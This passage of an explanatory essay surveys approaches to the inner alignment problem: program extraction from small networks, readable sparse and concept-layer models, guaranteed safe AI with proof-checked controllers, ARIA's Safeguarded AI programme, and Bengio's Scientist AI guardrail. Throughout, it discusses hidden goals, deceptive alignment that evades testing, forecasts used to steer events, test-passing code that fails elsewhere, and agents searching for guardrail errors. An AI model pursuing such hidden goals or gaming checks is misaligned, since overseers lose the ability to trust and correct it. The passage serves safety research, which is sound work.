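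In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) automated this for very small recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and carry forward a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as memory. For each task, their method, MIPS, trains networks of different sizes to find the smallest that gets every test case right. It then rewrites that network in an equivalent but simpler form and rounds any weights that are very close to whole numbers.

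MIPS then looks for a pattern in the hidden states. If they form a few tight clusters or a regular grid, MIPS can replace them with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a lookup table. It then searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and inserts them into a Python program.

One network learned to add two binary numbers. Its 10,000 recorded hidden states formed just four clusters, as many as two bits can label. MIPS tried all 24 ways of assigning the labels and kept the one that gave the shortest program. The program goes through the numbers one column at a time from the right. The digits in the current column are c and d, and b is a bit left over from the previous column. The two lines that do the work are:

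next_a = b ^ c ^ d

next_b = b + c + d > 1

The symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1, so *a* is the digit to write down. The second line gives 1 when at least two of the bits are 1, so *b* is the carry. Here is the program adding 3 and 3, which are both 011 in binary:

| Column | Carry in (b) | Digits (c, d) | Digit written (next_a) | Carry out (next_b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
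| Twos | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The written digits, read from the bottom up, are 110, which is binary for 6. This is the column addition that children learn at school. Gradient descent found this method from examples alone, and a reader can see that it will also work for numbers that weren't among the examples. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with a formal proof.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 by writing code from examples, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the success rate of just over half measures only how well MIPS extracts programs from trained networks.

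MIPS extracted a program for adding binary numbers, but not for adding numbers in base 3 or for finding the largest number so far in a sequence. In some networks the hidden states were too noisy to give a correct table. Others stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS could not convert to bits or whole numbers. All of the networks were tiny, and no task needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers.

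Even a successfully extracted program can be hard to read. Michaud and colleagues show two short Python programs from a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list. One keeps the last five numbers in five variables and adds them. The other, which MIPS produced without its simplifying steps, starts with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates the second value with the formula b − c − d − e + x + 480. The constants cancel out and the answers are right, but few people would guess what the program is for.

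Developers would also have to run the extracted program instead of the network. If they kept running the network and used the program only to explain it, the two might agree on every test but behave differently in a new situation.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, an AI research company, proposed making an AI system's reasoning readable. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* describes the goal of this approach, called "cognitive emulation", as a system that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The approach imitates human reasoning in steps that people can follow, but it does not copy a brain, despite its name.

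Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* proposes building a system out of components and using large language models sparingly, for specific and predictable tasks. To check an invoice, for example, a language model might extract the amounts, ordinary code might add them up, and another model might draft a query about any discrepancy. People could read everything that passed between the components.

The language models would still be opaque, but a component that only ever receives one narrow question has little opportunity to act on a hidden goal. The design therefore limits the inner alignment problem, but it would avoid the problem only if developers replaced the language models with parts they could read.

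Human reasoning is also an imperfect standard, because people can't explain everything they do. Strong chess players often see a good move before they can say why it's good. A system that chose its moves the same way might be no easier to read than the player. If developers allow only steps that people can spell out, they may run into the same trouble as Cyc.

Conjecture says it settled on the idea after "many months of dead ends". It presents the idea as a way to control AI systems, which it considers much easier than making them want what people want. One sympathetic commenter expected the work to take 10 to 15 years, but thought conventional machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous in about 5. It is unclear what became of the programme. Conjecture's own description focuses on automating existing workflows, which is far from a general system that reasons as people do.

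### Networks trained to be readable

Another option is to keep gradient descent but use it to train networks that are simpler inside. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight has some effect, so each neuron has many connections. The researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

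They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with similar training scores. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the place where the quotation has to close.

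A circuit for closing nested lists gave a better test of understanding. It estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both caused the model to make mistakes, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Reading the network let the researchers predict a failure in an unusual situation before anyone had seen it, which is what avoiding the inner alignment problem requires.

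But this was one of three circuits that the researchers chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. A weight can still take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

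Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. They have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with a translation between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark.

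*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that gives up much less capability but is readable in a much more limited way. An extra layer just before the model's output uses a library of over 33,000 named concepts, which an automatic annotator had marked in the training text. The score of each candidate word is an exact sum of contributions from up to 32 named concepts, up to 128 concepts that the model learned without labels, and a remainder. Users can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output.

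Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% below the average of six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the average of five comparable models, the best of which reached 55.4%. None of these models was near the frontier in 2026.

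These comparisons don't isolate how much performance is lost to readability, because the models also differ in their data and training. For a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data, over a roughly thousandfold range of compute. They report a small effect that did not grow with scale. All the figures come from the developer.

It is less clear how much the layer reveals. By the company's measure, concepts account for 89% of the scores that determine the tuned model's output, but this figure includes the concepts learned without labels. The named concepts mostly describe document topics, and an ordinary transformer, which nobody can read, still determines which concepts are active.

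### Whether readable means understood

Even if every part of a system is readable, the whole may be too big to understand. A person reading one rule a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read Cyc's 30 million rules once. They still would not know what the rules imply together, because the inference engine has to build arguments hundreds of steps long.

Conventional software has the same problem at a smaller scale. Tegmark and Omohundro note that people keep finding embarrassing security flaws in ssh and bash, basic programs for logging in to computers and giving them commands, even though anyone can read their source code. An unintended goal might be easier to notice than a small coding mistake, because it would affect many decisions, but it could be spread over thousands of lines that each look reasonable.

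Short programs can be hard to predict too. The rules of Conway's Game of Life take up a few lines, but you can't tell from reading them what a large pattern will do after a million steps. The simulated universes in the malign prior argument are an extreme case.

This matters because program extraction still selects programs by their behaviour. MIPS accepts a network if it gets every test case right, and favours simple formulas. A similar procedure applied to the original CoinRun levels would accept either "go right" or "get the coin", and would favour whichever made the shorter program. The only safeguard is a person reading the result. That is enough for a ten-line adder, but a reader will miss more in a larger program.

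Code written by a language model needs even more careful reading, because the model is itself an opaque network. If the model had a goal of its own, it could write harmful code that looks harmless to a reviewer. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want every program to come with a proof that a simple, trusted checker can verify, so that they don't have to rely on people reading the code.

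## Accepting only outputs that come with a proof of safety

People can sometimes prove that a system is safe without understanding how it works internally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that rely on this, called guaranteed safe AI. An opaque network proposes an action, or a controller that will choose many actions, and developers use the proposal only if it passes a mathematical check.

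The check requires a mathematical world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier establishes whether the proposal meets the specification in the model, ideally by checking a formal proof. People need good reason to trust all three, but they don't need to be able to interpret the network that makes the proposal.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable world model might be easier to produce than a readable policy network, since the rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They consider this an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one field to another.

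The design also depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. A certificate is extra information that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. For example, it takes some searching to discover that 8,633 is not prime, but anyone given the certificate "89 × 97" can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, an AI can do the hard work of finding a proof and leave the checking to the kind of simple program that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker.

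### A controller for a water tank

Suppose the water level in a tank must stay between 10 and 90 centimetres. Each minute, a controller adds enough water to raise the level by u, which can be anything from 0 to 10 cm. People draw off enough to lower it by d. Nobody knows d in advance, but the world model assumes that it is always between 2 and 6 cm. If the level is now x, then

next level = x + u − d

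The tank starts at 50 cm. An AI that nobody trusts proposes a very small neural network as the controller:

h₁ = max(0, 40 − x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 60)

u = 4 + 0.2·h₁ − 0.2·h₂

Along with the network, the AI supplies a certificate containing the claim that whenever the level is between 20 and 80 cm, it will still be in that range a minute later. The certificate divides the range into three bands so that the claim is easy to check.

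The checker takes each band in turn. For levels from 20 to 30, h₁ is between 10 and 20 and h₂ is 0, so u is between 6 and 8. The lowest possible next level comes from the lowest starting level, the smallest inflow and the largest demand. The highest comes from the opposite extremes.

| Level now | Inflow u | Lowest next level | Highest next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 6 to 8 | 20 + 6 − 6 = 20 | 30 + 8 − 2 = 36 |
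| 30 to 70 | 2 to 6 | 30 + 2 − 6 = 26 | 70 + 6 − 2 = 74 |
| 70 to 80 | 0 to 2 | 70 + 0 − 6 = 64 | 80 + 2 − 2 = 80 |

Every result is between 20 and 80. Since the tank starts at 50, the level is in that range after one minute, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute. The level therefore never falls to 10 or rises to 90. Engineers call this a barrier certificate, because it specifies a boundary that the system starts inside and never crosses, with all the unsafe states on the other side.

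These three rows cover every level in the range and every possible pattern of demand, which testing could not do. The same method works for larger networks, but the bounds on the output get looser with each layer, so the checker may need many more bands.

Suppose the controller has a flaw that turns the inflow up to its full 10 cm whenever the level is above 65. Even with demand at its lowest, the tank takes nine minutes to rise from 50 to above 65, so shorter tests would all miss the flaw. The checker finds it immediately, because the highest next level in the bottom row becomes 80 + 10 − 2 = 88. No other certificate could prove this controller safe either, since a run of low demand can take the level past 90 in the model.

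The check works the same way whether the flaw was an accident or the AI wanted to flood the building, because the calculation depends on the controller, the certificate and the world model, not on the AI's goals. This is an advantage over testing, which has trouble ruling out deceptive alignment, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. A proof covers every situation in the world model, so a system gains nothing by behaving well only when it detects a test.

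### What the guarantee covers

The design limits the effects of the inner alignment problem but does not avoid it. The AI that proposed the controller still has whatever goal training gave it, and that goal can influence which of the many acceptable controllers it proposes. The check ensures only that the controller meets the specification in the model of the tank, so the real tank's safety depends on both the model and the specification being right.

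The model or the specification could be wrong. Somebody might attach a fire hose and draw off 12 cm in a minute, which the model rules out. Or a controller might keep the level safe but wear out the valve by slamming it open and shut every minute, which the specification doesn't cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a controller proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

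(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε for the tank is one in a million per minute. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 99.9% over a day, but only 59% over a year. A longer guarantee requires a much better model, or a way to notice when the model has failed.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If demand rose above 6 cm, a monitor would hand control to a simple backup that could bring the tank to a safe state. The backup has to suit the system, because just switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Developers can also approve a controller for a limited period and check it again before renewing the approval.

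### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

The tank is easy to model because people affect it only through one number. Most things people want from a very capable AI depend on far more than one number.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson thinks that even if they did, it would be very difficult to get models and data on starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades. A talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that proposals involving biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One of its examples is recently discovered RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles, for reasons nobody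 understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose some applications that avoid this difficulty and others that face it. They think a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens could be built without a complicated world model. They also propose an AI that could verify, for any given genetic sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below some limit, which would require a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. They accept that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

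In the most ambitious version of their plan, researchers would derive world models from the laws of physics and prove that each simplification preserves whatever matters for safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design in its research agenda, but says that such models "remain challenging to construct".

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by specifying a set of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. The proof then covers human behaviour without anyone having to predict it. The tank model treats demand this way, and Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses do the same with unpredictable bits. But a wider set makes the proof harder to find, and may make it impossible. If people could draw 12 cm every minute, they would eventually empty the tank whatever the controller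 did, because it can add only 10 cm a minute. If a model allowed for everything people might do, very little could be proved safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two broader replies. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and explicit assumptions are easier for regulators and the public to challenge, but stating them doesn't make them more accurate.

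Their other reply is that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in an opaque network. Developers could use such a network as the world model, but then they would have to trust its predictions, which is the same difficulty that affected agents with a mathematical goal. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a trained black-box simulator only one level above having no world model.

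### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not determine which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives an example of a specification. In simplified notation, it is

P( someone is harmed with the AI in control, and would not have been if it did nothing ) < 1/10,000

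The comparison with doing nothing means the AI isn't responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. "Harmed" is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

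A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system searches for ways to satisfy it. The proposing AI does search this way, so a gap between the specification and what people want could matter a great deal. If developers train a network to recognize harm, its errors become part of the specification, and a valid proof would establish the wrong property.

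Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. For example, nobody can state formally what it means for a car's camera software to recognize every pedestrian, but it is much easier to state that the car must not hit anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help find cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can decide which they prefer. They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do. But if an approach only needs an AI that understands "don't hurt anyone" roughly as people do, that is a weaker requirement than a definition that has to withstand a determined search for loopholes.

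### The falling cost of proofs

Until recently, formal proof took too much work to be practical for most software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, gives the example of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler, needed about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years of work.

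AI is changing this quickly. In a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, cited by ARIA, language models had to write programs that met 12,504 formal specifications and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use for proofs. Models have improved a lot since then, so they would probably do better now.

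This progress doesn't require anybody to trust the models, because the checker rejects any bad proof and the model can try again. So the cost objection is weaker than it was when Dickson wrote in 2024, and it may soon matter little for ordinary software.

Better theorem proving may not make proofs about the physical world easy to produce. It helps once there is a model and a specification to prove things about, but it doesn't reveal how cells work or what people would count as harm. Even for software, a proof about source code doesn't cover mistakes that a compiler introduces or faults in the chip that runs the program. Engineers can extend proofs to those layers, but ARIA notes that the behaviour of many chips is described only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

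*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. It also argues that developers who used AI only in this way, and gave up generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the effort comes at the start, because later systems could reuse the same specifications and methods of proof. Such reuse is plausible for a series of similar controllers, but less so for a general assistant that gets a new kind of request every few seconds.

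### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, with a budget of £59 million, set out in 2024 to show that guaranteed safe AI could work in practice. Dalrymple, its first director, planned what he called a gatekeeper. AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write world models and specifications, and people would review every change. A much more capable model could then produce a controller and a proof that the controller was safe.

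ARIA planned to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. More broadly, Dalrymple hoped that AI developers and governments might agree to use the most advanced AI only inside gatekeepers. He estimated that such an agreement would be stable only if gatekeepers could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years and, in the meantime, produced more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

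In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award to a non-profit that would have developed the machine learning for the gatekeeper, and spent the money on tools for writing and checking models and proofs instead. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

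ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems. The original aim was to show that gatekeepers could be a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA says rapid progress disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as technical adviser. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

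Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. The world model describes mostly code and hardware, so Dickson's objection about biology hardly applies. HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, set a precedent about a decade ago by showing that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The need has since grown. In October 2026, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

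ARIA offered £20 million for this work. It planned to fund three to six teams to build important security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team to attack the results in every eight-week cycle. The attacks are necessary because, as ARIA accepts, a specification may be incomplete or leave out real threats. One early idea was a verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids and water systems use.

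ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has produced few results so far. ARIA has not reported deploying an AI system with the kind of safety guarantee it set out to demonstrate. In one of the earlier projects, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and began working with companies on possible uses. As of early December 2026, the programme had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call. Work on the underlying theory and tools continues, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

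The change of direction also affects how the programme could help with the inner alignment problem. A gatekeeper would restrict what a misaligned AI could do when people used it. Verified firewalls and operating systems would make some attacks by AIs or people harder, but would not restrict how others used AI.

The tools might still influence how developers train AI. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use them to set tasks in which a model must write code and prove it correct. A model can pass a set of tests with code that fails on other cases, but a proof has to cover every case, so the checker would be much harder to fool. A model that pursues high scores would still have an incentive to exploit anything the specification left out.

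So it matters who writes the specifications. Ammann expects people to focus on auditing them and the assumptions behind each proof, while AI produces most of the rest. But AI will also help draft the specifications and world models, and a checker can't detect whether a draft describes the right thing. How much AI can speed up the work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions.

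## Systems trained to predict and explain instead of to act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, thinks developers can build a network with no goal by training it to explain and predict the world, without rewarding it for changing the world. Such a network wouldn't need a safety proof to limit what it could do in pursuit of a hidden goal.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the proposed system Scientist AI. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop it. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, or $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

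Large language models also begin by learning to predict, but they predict text, most of it written by people with goals. To continue a conversation convincingly, a model has to write what such a person would say, which may include lies or pleas not to be shut down. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people like. Bengio and his colleagues think both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended, and Scientist AI leaves out both.

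### From text to probabilities

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. The first step, called contextualization, is to rewrite the training data. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, for example that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true although the claim is false. The system treats the claim as a separate statement and has to estimate how likely it is to be true.

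The 2025 proposal has two components. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that might explain the data, and an inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. In the 2026 version, a network called the Predictor estimates the probabilities, and an Explainer generates statements that might help. If somebody asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might generate a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate how likely the sketch is to be correct.

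The probabilities are supposed to follow Bayes' rule. As in Solomonoff induction, every extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, and theories that make the data more likely gain weight.

Suppose a hospital's computers have failed a few times, and two theories explain the failures equally well. Under the "harmless" theory, software updates play no part. Under the "clash" theory, some updates conflict with an old database. The "clash" theory takes three more bits to state, which makes it eight times less likely at the outset, so the weights are 8/9 for "harmless" and 1/9 for "clash".

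An AI agent now proposes to install an update. The chance that the patient records fail today is 0.1% on the harmless theory and 20% on the clash theory. The inference machine should answer

(8/9 × 0.1%) + (1/9 × 20%) ≈ 2.3%

Ordinary training might produce a network that uses only the harmless theory and outputs 0.1%, because that theory fits the past data as well as any mixture does. Averaging over the theories also includes the less likely theory's prediction of harm.

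No computer can list every theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on specialized problems with short theories. The 2026 paper is entirely theoretical and specifies what contextualization must achieve, but it doesn't give an algorithm for it.

### Blocking actions that are too risky

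Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for other AIs by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. In the simplest version, it blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a fixed limit. If the hospital's limit is 1%, it blocks the update.

A fixed limit works badly when the risk is already high. If failing hardware puts the chance of a breakdown at 2%, a guardrail with a limit below that will block every action, however harmless. The rule in the 2026 paper compares the probability of harm if the action goes ahead with the probability if it doesn't. It converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the action if it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more. With α set to 0.5, an action can raise the odds of harm by up to about 65%.

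| Proposed action | Chance of failure without it | Chance of failure with it | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old emails | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.2 | Allow |
| Install the update | 0.1% | 2.3% | 3.2 | Block |
| Archive old emails while hardware is failing | 2% | 2.4% | 0.2 | Allow |

Bengio and colleagues state this rule for the system's own answers, which it can withhold. To apply the rule to an agent's actions, developers would also need a safe default, like the water tank's backup controller, because blocking an action can itself do harm. The blocked update, for example, might have fixed a security flaw.

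Small risks can also add up. Ten actions that each raise the log-odds of failure by 0.4 would all pass, but if their effects accumulate, the chance of failure goes from 0.1% to about 5%. The 2026 paper accepts that safe steps don't guarantee a safe sequence, and suggests giving the whole sequence a risk budget.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested other guardrails that rely on prediction and found that giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. Using predictions to constrain an agent could protect against harm, but the benefit varied between models and environments. It could also reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, and it cost much more to run. The experiments did not include Scientist AI, which might make better predictions.

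### Why no goal is supposed to form

According to the 2025 proposal, an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals (preferences for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI is supposed to have intelligence but no goals, and it can affect the world only by outputting probabilities.

The main reason to expect Scientist AI to have no goals is its training target. In reinforcement learning, a network can score better by changing the world. For Scientist AI, the correct answer to each question is a conditional probability, and the data and the prior weights on theories determine it before training starts. In the example, the correct answer is 2.3% whatever the hospital does after reading it.

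Developers must never reward the network for the effects of its answers or use those effects to choose between saved copies of it. They can add records of what happened later to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance.

The training target also differs from the reward in CoinRun, where "go right" and "get the coin" both earned the full reward. Only one set of answers to all possible questions has zero error, so a predictor that lies about harm can't have zero error. According to the 2025 proposal, more computing power should therefore make the system safer by bringing it closer to the correct answers.

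No real network will reach zero error, and training might produce a dangerous predictor along the way. The central theorem of the 2026 paper limits the probability of this at every step of training:

P(predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialized predictors with similar error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

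The 2026 paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. It imagines a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for a particular harm to occur. If 1% of predictors make any one of those mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C to be small too, because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm.

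### Predictions that change events

Suppose many people read a system's forecast of whether a bank will fail this week. If the forecast is below 20%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 20% or more, they withdraw their money and the true chance is 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate.

If developers trained the system on the outcomes of its published forecasts, it would score better by publishing a 99% chance of a bank run, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. It could learn to cause bank runs even though nobody had given it a goal involving banks. Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive, but even an honest system would have to choose between two accurate forecasts.

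The 2025 proposal suggests asking about a world in which Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else, so nobody there acts on its answer. In the example, the chance that the bank fails in that world might be 5%. Publishing the forecast can't change that figure, because people read the forecast only in the real world.

With this remedy, an answer about a world without forecasts may be wrong about the actual one, but it can still be useful. A flood forecast, for example, can give the number of deaths to expect without a warning. A guardrail can't rely on such answers alone, because it has to predict what will happen if an action or answer goes ahead. The remedy also depends on the network giving honest answers. A network with a hidden goal could give deliberately false answers about the hypothetical world too, and nobody could observe that world to check them.

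In the 2026 design, the network also predicts what would happen if each possible answer were released. Ordinary code then looks for an answer that would still be accurate after people had read it. If there are several, the code follows a written rule, such as choosing the one with the least predicted harm, which would favour 5% for the bank. Sometimes no answer would stay accurate. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic might keep drivers at home and a forecast of clear roads might bring them out, so each would prove false. The code then picks the least inaccurate answer. Choosing forecasts for their effects is a way of steering the world, but people can read the rule the code follows.

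A predictor with a hidden goal could also steer events using only accurate forecasts, as another example in the 2026 paper shows. A counter moves up or down by one at each step. If the system announces a chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is accurate. The system could bring the counter to 10 by announcing 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

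A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't do this. It has to treat up and down symmetrically, so when the counter is at zero it must announce 50%, whereas a system aiming for 10 would announce 75%. It could still steer the counter towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They also require only the training process to be symmetric, since a network that is still learning will make errors that favor one direction.

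### Putting a predictor in a loop

Many uses of a predictor don't require it to act. Scientists could ask it which theories fit their data and what a proposed experiment would probably show, then run the experiment themselves.

But a user could also ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The predictor would then be part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues recognize in their 2025 proposal that users might do this deliberately or by accident. They propose that Scientist AI screen questions and answers for harm, and that access to the system be controlled. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

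The 2026 paper predicts that developers will build agents this way, with planning and tool use in separate code that people can audit. It leaves the safety of those agents to future work.

The loop itself doesn't necessarily create an inner alignment problem, because a person supplies its goal, as a programmer supplies a utility function. The goal may be malicious or badly chosen, but it isn't hidden. Asking what an agent would do is riskier than asking what each action would cause, because an accurate prediction of a dangerous agent includes its dangerous plans.

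An agent that searches widely will also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. The guardrail therefore has to be accurate on plans selected to get past it, and the 2026 theorem doesn't cover that case.

Bengio says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. TRT World reports that he plans to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

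### Whether the predictor would stay without goals

The Predictor is still a large neural network that training selects based on its answers, and nobody can interpret it well enough to rule out that it has a goal. All three conditions for the inner alignment problem therefore still hold.

Scientist AI has a better training signal than the CoinRun agent. The data determine a correct probability for every question, so developers can train it on invented questions about harm without waiting for harm to occur. Bengio and colleagues argue that this turns generalizing to new situations into an optimization problem, which more computing power can address.

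But developers can't calculate most of the correct answers, so they have to train the network on a sample of the possible questions, making its answers consistent with the data and with each other. The 2026 paper assumes that errors will become rare on the questions people later ask. Even then, the network could be confidently wrong about a few unusual questions, and those might be the ones that matter for a hidden goal.

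The network might also learn to treat "X is true" as if it meant "a well-informed person would say X", much like the system that gives the label its engineer would give. This could happen because, outside mathematics and measurement, nearly all of its data will be records of what people said. The 2026 paper replies that facts explain these records more compactly than opinions do, but leaves this for experiments to test. It also concedes that the network may hold beliefs that it never expresses in words.

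The chatbot calculation is weaker than it looks, because a single cause can produce many mistakes. The CoinRun agent missed coins on many levels because of one tendency to go right, and one hidden goal could produce all 10,000 of the guardrail's mistakes. The theorem still applies to hidden goals, because it counts dangerous predictors regardless of what makes them dangerous, but R could then be far larger than 10^(−20,000).

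C could also be large, because training can produce unwanted behaviour without rewarding it, as it did in CoinRun. The 2026 paper accepts that training might favour dangerous predictors by accident, but argues that it is unlikely to favour them much.

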